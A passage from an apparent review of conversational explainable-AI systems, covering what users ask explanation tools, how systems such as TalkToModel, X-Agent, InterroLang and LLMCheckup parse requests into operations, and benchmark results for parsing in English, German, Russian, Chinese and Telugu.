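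The evidence is narrow because the study covers only twelve people from one profession and a single tool, and it does not report how often each need occurred. A tool with unfamiliar controls will also prompt questions about those controls. But *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad et al., 2025) provides similar evidence from a very different group. It used the bank to sort feedback on a tool that predicts the outcome of fertility treatment. Users mostly questioned the tool's design and features, including features that the model did not have, and said less about the model's reasoning.

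Sipos and colleagues also found the bank hard to apply. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", and they spent a lot of time telling the questions apart. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, shortened the bank because participants would have needed too long to read it.

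### A coverage estimate

By a rough estimate, attribution, counterfactual and what-if methods cover 61% of what people asked in the Titanic dialogues (223 of 368 counts). Together, these methods address six of the query types: why (73), what-if (72), feature importance (31), how to improve (24), comparison of groups (22) and contrastive (1).

The other 145 questions are about the data (54), who has the best score (20), the model itself (14) and what the system knows about the user (57). A button prompted the questions in the last group. Without them, the total is 311, and the share with a matching method rises to 72%.

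Kuźba and Biecek counted dialogues rather than queries, so these figures are shares of dialogues. A user who asked ten what-if questions counts once for that type, and a user who asked three types of question counts once for each. A method that matches a type of question may still answer some of those questions poorly. For example, the "why" type includes "how was this calculated?", but a chart of feature contributions does not show the calculation.

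The estimate also depends on what counts as an explanation method. *From Black Boxes to Conversations* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2022) counts only methods that draw on the model's internal reasoning or on a stand-in that reveals some of it. By that definition, a what-if question with specific values needs no explanation method, because running the model on the changed case answers it. Excluding what-if questions and the closely related group comparisons leaves 129 of the 311, or 41%.

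The share would be even lower for the household robots, because why-questions and questions about how the robot decided together make up only 15% of the dataset by Wachowiak and colleagues. The Titanic chatbot was built to explain a model, and most of its users came from data science, so its share is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle.

Counting the questions in the bank gives another figure. Nguyen and colleagues split compound questions, which brought the total to 73, and judged that only 23 needed an explanation method. This count is a poor measure of demand, because a question that users ask daily counts the same as one they hardly ever ask. Eleven of the 73 are variants of one question, how the system will change over time.

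### What would answer the rest

Most requests without a matching method do have an answer, but it has to come from somewhere other than an analysis of the model.

| What would answer it | Examples of requests |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Where did the training data come from? What does this button do? What does this term mean? |
| Logs and case records | What temperature did you cook the food at? What do you know about me? |
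| Data queries | How many women survived? Which museum is this painting from? |
| Test results | How often does the system make mistakes? In which situations? |
| A named responsible person | Who is accountable for this system? Why does the bank use this feature at all? |

Documentation covers the largest part of the question bank. Nguyen and colleagues refer most questions about input, output and performance to datasheets and model cards, which help only if somebody has written them. Users of ordinary software have long had similar needs. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) classifies what they want explained, including terminology, privacy and the interface. One user was confused because an update had moved some functions, and the art historians similarly wanted to know how updates had changed their search tool.

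Test results can show how often a model errs, but someone who knows the model's purpose has to decide whether that is good enough. Nguyen and colleagues also found no suitable method for questions about why the developers had used a feature or left one out. An attribution can show how much the number of accounts lowered the applicant's score, but only the bank can justify counting accounts.

Some requests don't fit any row of the table. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 61 people typed 1,946 queries to a chatbot that could explain a loan model. Around 40% of the queries were based on five suggested questions. People also asked for the chatbot's own opinion, as in "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" They may have wanted a second judgement to compare with the model's, which neither an explanation of the model nor a document about it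 would provide.

These gaps matter for any system that chooses an explanation on the user's behalf. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, describe that choice formally. They write *E* for the set of available techniques and ω for the user's state of uncertainty, which consists of the input, the output and the particular gap in the user's understanding. *E*\*(ω) is the subset of techniques that would resolve the uncertainty. A *selection problem* occurs when the chosen technique ê lies outside that subset:

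ê ∉ *E*\*(ω)

Vlases and Morrison argue that users can't be expected to choose well and that the system should choose for them, but they have not tested this. Their approach also works only if *E*\*(ω) is not empty. If the applicant suspects that the bank has the wrong number of accounts on file, *E*\*(ω) is empty, and a system that must pick an attribution, a counterfactual or a what-if curve will give an irrelevant answer even if it interprets the question correctly.

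Developers can enlarge *E* by adding operations that are not explanation methods in the narrow sense. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that gives five types of explanation, one of which is about the data. Of 20 students and researchers who tried it, 67% said it met their overall needs. The participants all worked with AI and rated questions and answers that the researchers had sampled for them, so the figure does not show how well the system would answer questions people chose themselves.

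### Are these requests for explanation at all?

One could argue that explanation methods have no gap here, because someone who asks how many women survived or whether a hotel has a pool wants a fact, not an explanation, and an attribution method shouldn't be faulted for not providing it. The narrow definition used by Nguyen and colleagues supports this view and helps researchers identify which questions call for a new algorithm.

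Others define explanation more broadly. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) builds on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory, which ties explaining to answering questions, and finds the same idea implicit in much of the field. Liao and colleagues count information about data and performance as part of explainability. Sipos and colleagues add that a need should count as one even if no one can satisfy it. That seems right, since otherwise what counts as a user's need would depend on which methods exist.

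The reply makes a reasonable point about the word "explanation", but it doesn't help a designer much, because people don't sort their requests this way. Someone who asks "Why was I refused?" may want advice or may be checking for a clerical error, and by the narrow definition only the request for advice needs an explanation method.

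## How does a dialogue system turn a question into an explanation?

A dialogue-based explanation system must understand the question, choose an operation and fill in its details, run the operation on the model, word the reply, and keep track of what the conversation has covered. GUS, a dialogue program from 1977, already divided the work this way. Nguyen and colleagues built their explanation chatbot, X-Agent, on the design of GUS, and they note that most commercial digital assistants still follow it. Explanation systems differ most in how they work out what the user is asking for.

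### One question, step by step

Suppose the refused applicant, who has an income of 30,000 and six accounts, types "Would I get a yes if I had four accounts?" TalkToModel, the system by Slack and colleagues, translates such questions into a small formal language. In the notation of their worked examples, the translation, or *parse*, would look like this:

`predict(change(filter(data, id, 12), accounts, 4, set))`

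The program works from the innermost bracket outwards:

1. `filter` finds the applicant's record, here assumed to be number 12.
2. `change` sets the number of accounts to 4 in a copy of that record.
3. `predict` runs the model on the copy. The score is 50 − 5 − 4 = 41, so the model approves.
4. A template turns the result into a sentence, such as "With accounts set to 4, the model predicts approval."

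An operation's *slots* are the details it needs. Here they are the record number, the feature, the value, and whether to set, increase or decrease it. The system has to get the operation and every slot right, because a mistake in any of them changes the question it answers.

### Matching the question to a stored one

X-Agent stores the 73 questions of the XAI Question Bank and tries to identify which one the user is asking, without using a formal language. Few users will use the bank's exact wording, so Nguyen and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write 310 candidate paraphrases. They kept those that human annotators rated as more similar to the original question than different.

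X-Agent first replaces the names of features and outcomes in the user's question with placeholders, so "How could I change only Occupation to get >50K?" becomes "How could I change only FEATURE to get CLASS?" It then computes an *embedding* of the question, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, and a small neural network uses this to pick a stored question. If the network gives its best match a probability below 0.5, X-Agent asks the user to rephrase. *XAgent* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) describes a later version that offers the five closest stored questions instead.

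The researchers merged questions with identical answers into 52 groups, and the network picked the right group 72% of the time. On the 14 groups that need an explanation method, its accuracy was 85%. Accuracy fell to 55% when the network trained only on the original questions, without the paraphrases. But the test questions came from the same set of paraphrases as the training questions, so these figures don't show how accurate the system would be on questions users type themselves.

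This approach is simple and needs little data, and every match has a prepared answer. But the placeholders work only if users name features exactly as the dataset does, so an applicant who types "salary" instead of "income" may not get an answer. The system also picks only one stored question, so it can't handle a request that combines two.

Some questions have no agreed match. Three annotators rated the similarity of "How is this instance not predicted A?" and "How is the result B for this instance possible?" as 6, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale. More training cannot teach a classifier the right answer when people disagree about it this much.

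### Translating the question into a formal language

A dialogue system can translate questions into a formal language, which builds requests from parts. This lets it handle every combination of feature, number and group of people, which no list of stored questions could do. In TalkToModel, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. Slack and colleagues made the commands resemble English because language models then translated questions into them more accurately.

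An unconstrained language model may write a command that does not run. TalkToModel prevents this with *guided decoding*. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. TalkToModel sets the probability to zero for any token that the grammar does not allow at that point. It also adapts the grammar to the dataset and the question. For the example model, the grammar would accept only the features "income" and "accounts", and their values could only be numbers the user has mentioned.

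To train the translator, Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates, such as "Explain the predictions on data with [feature] greater than [value]", and filled them in automatically to produce tens of thousands of question-parse pairs. For testing, they wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid crowdworkers to reword them. They counted a parse as correct only if it exactly matched the researchers' parse.

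The best translator scored 63.5% on questions about a loan model, 66.4% on a model that predicts reoffending, and 76.8% on a diabetes model. Copying the parse of the most similar training question scored between 8% and 22%. *Explainability Assistant* (2026), which presents a newer system, cites only the highest score, 76.8%. The translator did much worse when a question combined operations in a way not covered by the training data, scoring 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2% respectively. Guided decoding ensures that a command will run, but it may still be the wrong command.

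### Labelling the intent and the details

*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended TalkToModel to models that classify text, such as hate speech detectors. It replaced the translator with two small taggers trained on top of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. One labels the whole question with an operation, and the other labels the words that fill slots. Given "Show me 3 examples similar to id 12", the first should choose `similar`, and the second should mark 3 as a number and 12 as a record.

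This design lets the program detect when a request is unclear or incomplete. If several operations receive high scores, InterroLang asks the user which one they meant. If the user asks for a counterfactual without specifying a text, the system asks which text to use.

The taggers parsed between 79% and 84% of questions correctly, depending on the dataset. A prompted language model about 25 times as large parsed 67% to 73% correctly. The test questions are more realistic than X-Agent's, because ten students typed them while trying out the system. However, the students had backgrounds in computer science or computational linguistics, and they took some questions directly from examples in the interface. The taggers also need labelled training data for every operation, so adding an operation means retraining them.

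### Prompting in two stages

*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) avoids training. A single language model does the task, interprets the user's questions about it, produces explanations and takes part in the dialogue. It interprets questions using instructions and worked examples in its prompt.

The difficulty is which examples to include. The usual method picks those most similar to the user's question, and it may miss the operation the user needs. Wang and colleagues therefore split the job in two, which they call *multi-prompt parsing*. The first prompt shows every operation in a simplified form and asks the model to choose one. The second gives two to seven examples of that operation and asks for the full command. For "What are the feature attributions for ID 42 based on the integrated gradients?", the model first writes `nlpattribute`, the name of the attribution operation,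 and then `filter id 42 and nlpattribute integrated_gradient`. (Integrated gradients is one method of computing attributions.)

On 119 test questions, the largest model tested scored 88.24% this way and 67.23% with guided decoding. But the scores were sensitive to the maximum output length. Raising it from 10 to 20 tokens lowered one model's accuracy from 84.87% to 71.43% and raised another's from 74.79% to 82.35%. The main comparison uses the better setting for each model, which makes the new method look somewhat better.

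Since nothing constrains the model's output, the system has to check it afterwards. If the command contains a record number that the user never typed, the system deletes the number. If the model names an operation that does not exist, the system substitutes the most similar existing operation.

### CoXQL: a test for parsers

Each of these systems had its own operations and test questions, which makes their scores hard to compare. Wang, Anikina and colleagues addressed this with *CoXQL* (2024), a dataset of explanation requests and their correct parses. It covers 31 operations, of which 23 are main operations and eight are filters and connecting words such as "and". Seven of the operations take additional details. For attribution, for example, users can specify how many features to see and which method to use. Some operations, such as making a model unlearn a training example, did not yet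 exist in any system.

The researchers took suitable questions from InterroLang and LLMCheckup and wrote new ones in the style of InterroLang's users. They then had ChatGPT reword the questions while leaving the parses alone, which it did not always do. In one case it changed a request for all features into a request for the single most important one, and the researchers had to correct the parse. The dataset has 1,179 pairs, and the researchers wrote another 112 by hand for testing.

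They also improved two-stage prompting with *template checks*, which compare the model's draft with the expected form of the command and with the user's own words. The table shows the share of test questions that seven language models parsed exactly right.

| Model | Parameters | Guided decoding | Two-stage prompting | Two-stage with template checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 1 billion | 59.29% | 59.29% | 77.88% |
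| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 79.65% | 74.34% | 83.19% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 78.76% | 78.76% | 87.61% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 7 billion | 65.49% | 67.25% | 85.84% |
| sqlcoder | 7 billion | 86.73% | 79.65% | 88.50% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 84.07% | 67.26% | 86.73% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 83.19% | 68.14% | 93.81% |

Copying the parse of the most similar stored question scored 44.25%. Two-stage prompting on its own no longer led, as it had on the LLMCheckup questions. It did worse than guided decoding for four models, equally well for two, and better only for CodeQwen1.5.

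The checks improved every model, and they mattered more than size. Falcon with checks beat an unchecked version of Llama 3 seventy times as large. Many of the larger model's errors were apparently in the details. For example, unchecked models tended to list several measures of performance when a user asked for only one, such as accuracy. Small differences in the table mean little because each test question counts for almost one percentage point.

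No model correctly parsed the question "Top 3 important features for id 3!" with any parsing method. The correct parse is `filter id 3 and nlpattribute topk 3 default`. With guided decoding, the models' parses kept the limit of three features but specified an attribution method that the user had not mentioned. With template checks, the parses left the attribution method at its default but covered all the features instead of three.

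Wang and colleagues conclude that requests with several slots remain very hard for language models. That is true by their measure, exact matching, which penalises a small slip as heavily as a counterfactual given in place of an attribution. But the slips here would do little practical harm. A user who asks for the top three features and sees every feature ranked can read off the top three, and one who gets the top three from a different method still has roughly what they asked for. The scores may therefore understate how often users would get a usable reply.

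In other ways the test is too easy. It excludes requests that combine several operations. Many questions identify a case by number, as in "Why do you predict instance 2451?", but a loan applicant would not phrase a question that way. The questions are all in English, though a later dataset, MultiCoXQL, extends them to other languages.

These models are also old now (Llama 3 dates from 2024). Current language models can write long programs, so they would probably make far fewer mistakes with slots. CoXQL's scores are most useful for comparing methods and for showing that simple checks can make up for a weak model.

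### Letting the language model call tools

Newer systems usually drop the special grammar. The developer describes each operation to a language model as a function with named inputs. The model decides which function to call, fills in the inputs in a fixed format, receives the result and writes a reply. Feldhus and colleagues suggested this in 2023 as a next step for InterroLang. *Explainability Assistant* uses this method to explain models of energy consumption, and argues that structured calls are more predictable than LLMCheckup's chain of prompts. ECHO, a 2025 system that Xuan and colleagues cite, also gives a language model tools.

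*SimXAI* (2026) replaced the conversational parts of an older, GUS-style agent with a language model that calls explanation tools. Participants then did better on their tasks and rated the interaction more highly. The language model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, from 2024, so this result probably underestimates what the approach can do now.

Tool calling needs no training examples for each operation, and it handles unusual phrasing. The main new risk is that the reply may not match what the tools returned. A template copies the computed number into a sentence every time, whereas SimXAI's replies "usually" preserve the tools' output. The system can still hallucinate, and the extra processing makes it slower. Unless the developer requires a tool call, a language model can also skip the tools and answer from general knowledge, and the user may not be able to tell that it did.

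### Running the operation and wording the result

A correct parse can leave some choices open. If a user asks why the model made a prediction, TalkToModel runs an attribution, but there are several attribution methods and they can disagree. Slack and colleagues have the system run a few of them and keep the most faithful. To measure this, the system adds small random changes to the features that a method ranks highest and records how much the prediction moves:

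Fudge(*f*, **x**, **m**) = (1/*N*) Σ |*f*(**x**) − *f*(**x** + **ε**ₙ ⊙ **m**)|

*f* is the model and **x** is the case. **m** has a 1 for each feature to disturb and a 0 for the rest, so multiplying it by the random noise **ε**ₙ (⊙) leaves the other features unchanged. The sum runs over *N* = 10,000 random draws. The system computes this for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half the features, and adds up the results. It selects the method with the highest total.

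The test assumes that disturbing an important feature should have a large effect. But it measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes, which is only one meaning of "important". In the example model, the applicant loses 12 points for having six accounts instead of three and 5 points for earning 30,000 instead of 40,000, so accounts seem to matter most. However, the bank records income in tens of thousands, and the score changes by 5 points per unit of income but only 4 per account, so a method that ranks income first would do better on the test. If the bank recorded income in thousands, a method that ranks accounts first would do better.

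The system then puts the result into words, and here too it can add claims that nobody computed. In a sample conversation, X-Agent tells a 39-year-old that their "Age is too low" for a high-income prediction, and that the prediction would change if age rose to "at least 66.3" and the type of employer changed as well. The counterfactual method had found one altered profile, with an age of 66.3, but had not shown that every higher age would also work.

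In the loan example, that kind of wording could be false. The applicant would be approved in the counterfactual with four accounts, but "at most four" also includes one account, which scores 37 and leads to another refusal.

The 2024 version of XAgent passes its template answers to the language model Llama 2 to make them sound more natural, with instructions not to add or omit anything. Nguyen and colleagues point out some awkward sentences in the reworded answers, but they did not measure whether the rewording kept the meaning, which matters more than awkward phrasing.

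### Keeping track of the conversation

Follow-up questions often make no sense alone. To answer "What if they were twenty years older?", the system must identify who "they" are. TalkToModel has one operation that finds the last group or case the user selected and another that finds the last thing the system computed. If the previous question also referred back, the system follows the chain until it reaches an actual selection. InterroLang stores recent operations and record numbers to link "this sample" to the right text. The original X-Agent kept no such record and processed each question as if it were complete.

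Some follow-ups are more demanding. In *Mediators*, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) list several kinds, including questions that change the input ("What if we removed this word?"), narrow the explanation to one sentence, or introduce a different foil. They also argue that a system should keep track of what the user already knows. A list of past operations does not record this. For instance, the owner of the baking robot already knew that the cake had to stay cool, but a system without a record of that knowledge could parse the question perfectly and still repeat the fact.

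### Fluent answers to the wrong question

Most parsing errors don't produce an error message. Suppose TalkToModel's translator wrote `increase` instead of `set` when the applicant asked about having four accounts. The command would be grammatical, so guided decoding would let it through. The model would score the applicant as if they had ten accounts instead of four, get 17, and predict a refusal. The applicant would wrongly conclude that four accounts are not enough.

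TalkToModel's replies restate the condition, which is a partial safeguard. A careful reader could spot the mistake in a reply beginning "With accounts increased by 4", but not in one that said only "No, you would still be refused".

Slack and colleagues report that the conversational part of the system failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 messages in their user study. This sounds much better than the 76.8% score on their parsing test, but participants were working through set questions with clear wording, which must have helped. The count also gives little information about how often a command ran without error but answered a different question from the one asked.

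A vague question can get the wrong kind of explanation even when the parser works as intended. X-Agent would match "Why was I refused?" to the stored question "Why is this instance given this prediction?" and show an attribution, even to an applicant who wanted advice. A system that asks for clarification only when the match is uncertain wouldn't ask here, because the wording matches well.

CoXQL cannot detect this failure because its answer key is based on the same assumption. The key lists attribution as the correct operation for "Why do you predict instance 2451?" and self-explanation for "Clarify id 5678 with a reason." A parser that answered the first question by asking what the user wanted to find out would be marked wrong.

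Developers also disagree about which operation suits a clearly worded question. X-Agent answers "Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q?" with a counterfactual. For the similar question "Why is this instance not predicted to be Q?", TalkToModel computes feature importance for Q. Slack and colleagues report that their grammar can express 30 of 31 core questions from the XAI Question Bank, but nine of the 30 parses use some form of feature importance, including the parse for how two cases came to receive different predictions. The system therefore has a command for almost every question, but the 30 of 31 figure doesn't measure whether the result would satisfy the person who asked.

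The applicant may also ask for something outside the menu, such as "Who decided that accounts should count?" With guided decoding, the language model has to produce a valid command, unless the designer has included one for declining. LLMCheckup substitutes the most similar operation, which is useful when the model has slightly misspelt a name. But when the user wants something the system can't do, this substitution may replace the request with one the system can handle, such as an attribution for the number of accounts. X-Agent's threshold is safer because it allows the system to report that it has found no match.

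People also ask two things at once. One test question for TalkToModel was why the model had made a particular prediction and how to change it, which a refused applicant might well ask too. TalkToModel can join operations with "and" to answer both parts, although its low scores on unfamiliar combinations suggest that it will often fail. X-Agent has to choose one stored question, so it would answer at most one part.

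### A fixed menu or free chat?

Despite these limits, Wang and colleagues defend the menu in *CoXQL* over letting a language model talk freely, because explanations have to be faithful and freely generated text can't ensure this. If every reply comes from an operation, somebody can check the parse, rerun the computation and compare the two with the reply, which isn't possible with free text. In *Mediators*, Feldhus and colleagues add that people may trust plausible natural-language explanations without good reason.

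This is a good argument for computing the results, but having a menu does not guarantee that a system computes them. InterroLang's menu includes an operation that explains a prediction in ordinary prose. Feldhus and colleagues had ChatGPT write plausible explanations, then gave these as examples to another language model, Dolly, which wrote the ones users saw. Neither model had access to the internals of the classifier whose predictions they were explaining. Users nevertheless rated these explanations as more correct and more helpful than the feature attributions, which were computed from the classifier. LLMCheckup similarly prompts a language model to write its counterfactuals.

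The case against free chat has also weakened. In 2023, Feldhus and colleagues objected that nobody could connect ChatGPT to other models to explain them. Tool calling now makes this possible, and it allows a compromise in which users talk freely while the factual claims come from a fixed set of functions. The language model can then respond to a vague "why?" with a clarifying question, or reply that no function fits, without running a computation. Developers would still need to check the reply's claims about the explained model against the tools' output, or display that output beside the reply.

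## How well are requests in other languages understood?

The parser scores so far come from English questions, but a bank's customers may type "why was I refused?" in another language. Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing*, tested parsers in English, German, Russian, Chinese and Telugu. They built MultiCoXQL by translating CoXQL, the English set of explanation requests, and also built Compass, which contains requests in which users supply their own text. Telugu has tens of millions of speakers in southern India, but it is the only one of the five languages they class as *low-resource*, meaning that relatively little text is available for training language models in it.

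### Translating the requests

For MultiCoXQL, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro translated every question in CoXQL. The correct parses were not translated, so the same formal command is the right answer in all five languages. Native speakers then checked whether each translation was correct and kept the original meaning, and fixed those with problems.

Many of the errors came from technical vocabulary. "Gold labels", a term for the correct answers in a dataset, became "gold stickers" in Russian. Gemini also sometimes responded to a request instead of translating it. Asked to translate "offer a plain-English interpretation for id 201" into Russian, it asked for the text it was supposed to interpret.

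Some translation problems can't be fully fixed. Telugu has no equivalent of "unlearn", so the translation uses a word for "forget". Russian can use the same word, *tochnost*, for both accuracy and precision, which are different measures of a model's performance, so a Russian speaker who asks for *tochnost* could mean either.

The team measured agreement between reviewers only for German and Chinese, where it was high. They had trouble recruiting several reviewers for Telugu, a low-resource language, so the quality of the Telugu corrections is less certain.

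### How far accuracy falls

The scores are *micro-F1*, which combines two kinds of error. A false positive is an answer the system gave that was wrong, and a false negative is a right answer it missed:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

"Micro" means that the counts for all operations are added together before dividing. If each request has one correct parse and the system gives one parse, every mistake adds one false positive and one false negative, so the score equals the percentage of requests parsed correctly. The test set has about 110 requests, so each accounts for roughly 0.9 points.

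These are the scores for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of the three models tested:

| Language | Guided decoding | Two-stage prompting | Two-stage with template checks | Guided multi-prompt parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.71 | 91.14 | 94.69 | 88.50 |
| Chinese | 68.14 | 55.75 | 57.52 | 88.50 |
| German | 59.29 | 46.02 | 48.67 | 77.88 |
| Russian | 69.03 | 58.41 | 64.60 | 85.84 |
| Telugu | 63.72 | 40.71 | 42.48 | 77.88 |

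The last column shows results for a new method by Wang and colleagues. Of the three older parsers, two-stage prompting with template checks scores highest in English, but its score drops by more than half in Telugu. So a developer who chose a parser by its English score would pick one of the worst for Telugu speakers.

The same parser scores only 48.67 in German, so a shortage of Telugu training text cannot fully explain its failures in Telugu. Guided decoding, which lets the model write only commands that fit a grammar, does equally well in English and Telugu, so the model evidently understood many Telugu requests that it failed to parse with the other method. Wang and colleagues point out that without a grammar, models more often choose the wrong operation or invent one. But the two methods also put different examples in the prompt, so the grammar may not explain the whole difference.

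The exact figures need some caution because even the English scores vary between papers. In *CoXQL*, Wang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did much better with guided decoding than with two-stage prompting. The later paper reports the reverse on what should be the same English test, with 63.72 for guided decoding and 88.50 for two-stage prompting. The change of measure is unlikely to explain the reversal, so something else in the set-up probably changed, such as the model version or the prompts. Comparisons between languages within the table are safer because the set-up was the same.

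### Guided multi-prompt parsing

The new parser combines two-stage prompting with a grammar. It processes a request in four steps:

1. It has already computed an average embedding for each operation from the training questions that call for it. It now compares the user's request with these averages and keeps the closest few operations. For "Show me 10 most important samples for ID 68", the candidates include feature attribution and `influence`, which finds the training examples that most affected a prediction.
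2. It builds a prompt from the training questions most similar to the request, taking some from each candidate operation.
3. The language model chooses an operation. A simple grammar allows only the names of operations.
4. The model receives more examples of the chosen operation and fills in the details, such as the record number. A second grammar allows only details that this operation accepts.

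With all three models, this parser beat every older one in all four languages other than English. With Qwen2.5-72B, it beat the best older parser by 14 to 20 points. Phi-4, a smaller model with 14 billion parameters, scored 77.88 in Telugu with this parser, up from 53.98 with guided decoding.

In English, the new parser scored lower than the best older one with two of the three models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the grammar, which restricts what the model can write. The model rarely strays from the expected form in English, so the grammar has few errors to prevent. The first step may also reduce accuracy somewhat. If the right operation is not among the closest few, the prompt contains no examples of it, which is the problem two-stage prompting was meant to avoid.

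The same step may limit the parser in Telugu. It relies on a small multilingual embedding model, and copying the parse of the question that model judged most similar scored 44.25 in English and 25.66 in Telugu. The team also used the model to compare translations with the English originals, and the measured similarity of the Telugu training questions fell from 55% to 53% after a native speaker corrected them. This is more likely because the embedding model handles Telugu badly than because the corrections made the translations worse.

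### When users supply their own text

CoXQL's questions refer to cases by number, but someone who wants to know why a filter flagged their message will paste in the message. The system then has to identify the requested operation and find where the pasted text begins and ends. If it drops the "not" from "this film is not worth seeing", it will explain the prediction for a different sentence.

Compass tests both tasks for 11 operations. Wang and colleagues wrote ten English examples of each and had Gemini generate more, using film reviews, commonsense questions and claims about COVID-19 as the pasted texts. They discarded questions that did not fit the operation, which left 1,089 for training. They wrote another 109 questions by hand for testing. Gemini translated everything, and the team repeated each translation until the pasted text appeared word for word in the translated question.

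When prompted with examples, Qwen2.5-72B scored 93.63 in English, 77.27 in Telugu and 54.55 in Chinese at recognising the requested operation. A lack of Chinese training text probably doesn't explain the low Chinese score, because the model's developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company. The models sometimes wrote the operation's name in Chinese or Russian when the answer key had it in English. These answers count as wrong even though the model has understood the request. A grammar or a list of translated names would fix this mismatch.

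Finding the pasted text was harder. Qwen2.5-72B scored 89.09 in English, 45.45 in Chinese and 36.36 in Telugu. The answer format again explained part of the low Chinese score, which rose to 70.00 when the model repeated the whole question and marked the pasted text with symbols. None of the three alternative formats improved the Telugu score.

A version of BERT for Telugu, trained on the Compass questions, scored 78.38 on the same task with about 1/650 as many parameters. This suggests that a small specialised model can do much better than a large general one, but the scores may not be comparable. BERT labels a text token by token, and its scores don't correspond to whole numbers of requests, whereas the prompted models' scores do (36.36 is 40 out of 110). BERT may therefore have received credit for finding part of a text, while a prompted model had to find all of it.

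### Adding examples in the target language

A fairer comparison uses one model throughout. Wang and colleagues trained a multilingual version of BERT on only the English questions, then added 10% to 100% of the translated training questions for each language.

| Telugu examples added | Recognising the operation | Finding the pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.82 | 40.38 |
| 10% | 67.27 | 80.72 |
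| 50% | 77.27 | 82.06 |
| 100% | 84.55 | 85.16 |

Ten per cent, or about 109 questions, was enough to double the score for finding the pasted text. The other languages also improved, and the English scores did not fall. A few hundred translated questions seem worthwhile for a developer with a fixed list of operations.

The gains may be smaller with real users. Gemini translated both the training and the test questions, so a model trained on Gemini's Telugu translations may have learned some of their patterns of wording along with the language.

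### Have newer models closed the gap?

All three large models date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a rerun of MultiCoXQL or Compass on newer ones. The closest substitute is research on tool calling, a task much like parsing.

Older models were already better at choosing the right function than at getting the whole function call exactly right. *MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) tested models released up to April 2025 on voice commands in 52 languages. Without a worked example in the prompt, the best average was 86.61% for choosing the function and 34.05% for the whole call, with 57.37% in English and 6.81% in Amharic. With one example and more tailored instructions, models reached averages of 90.83% for the function and 42.65% for the whole call.

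In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) translated English requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo and tested 13 models, including GPT-5, with tools that accept only English values. Models often chose the right function but passed it a word copied from the request without translating it. A loan chatbot would make the same kind of mistake if it looked up the Telugu word for "accounts" in a table with English column names.

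This mistake was most common in Chinese and least common in Igbo, where more of the errors came from misunderstanding the request. Luo and colleagues also tested requests that kept the needed values in English and translated the rest. Several models, including GPT-5, then made fewer errors that stopped the call from running, and some did as well as they did with fully English requests. Instructions and extra translation steps also helped, but none fully restored English-level performance. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) reports that further training alone removes a large share of these errors.

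The newest results concern much longer tasks, such as planning a trip or filling a shopping cart. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 23 languages. All five did worse in the eight low-resource languages, which include Telugu, than in the high-resource ones, by 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, completed 44.8% of tasks in the low-resource languages and 51.3% in the high-resource ones.

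In one Telugu shopping task, Qwen 3.8 Max kept searching a Telugu catalogue with English phrases and found nothing. It completed the task only when it searched in Telugu, after more than 150 tool calls. Luo and colleagues had seen the reverse error, in which models entered values in the user's language where the tool required English. In both cases, the model must work out which language the tool requires.

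These gaps are far smaller than the 52-point gap between English and Telugu in the MultiCoXQL table, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to measure progress. A current model would probably parse a short Telugu request much better than Qwen2.5-72B did, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### What speakers of other languages ask

A perfect score on MultiCoXQL would not show what Telugu speakers want explained, because the requests are translated from English, so every language has the same requests, with the same share for each operation. The English originals don't record users' needs either, since researchers selected or wrote them to fit the operations. Writers for the Compass test set had to imagine being an end user, but their guideline also listed the operations, which real users may never have heard of, and required questions for each.

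Real requests may also differ from translated ones, since many Telugu speakers know some English and may mix the two languages or type Telugu in Latin letters. Such requests could be harder to parse than a clean translation, or easier, as with the requests by Luo and colleagues that kept their key terms in English.

There is little first-hand evidence. One example comes from the art historians who thought aloud in German while using an image search tool. For a larger study, *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews*, Obaidi, Deters and colleagues (2025) collected 2,366 reviews, most of them in German, of navigation apps made by Graphmasters. Two of the researchers found 158 needs for explanation in 148 of the reviews, about 6% of the total.

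Some reviewers asked direct questions, such as "Why does the app sometimes vibrate?" Others only expressed confusion, as in "Sometimes weird lines appear on the map." MultiCoXQL has nothing like the second kind of remark, which doesn't name an operation or ask for anything. The reviews also covered more than how the apps choose a route, including supported languages and planned versions.

Existing support articles or earlier replies to reviewers could answer 143 of the 158 needs, and the company wrote new replies for the other 15. This fits the earlier finding that much of what people ask calls for documentation. It is little evidence of whether German speakers ask different things from English speakers, because there was no matching set of English reviews. Reviews of a navigation app also give little indication of what someone refused a loan would ask. The search for needs started from a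 list of mostly English trigger phrases, which the researchers translated into German, although they also looked for needs the list had missed.

### Do people in different cultures want different explanations?

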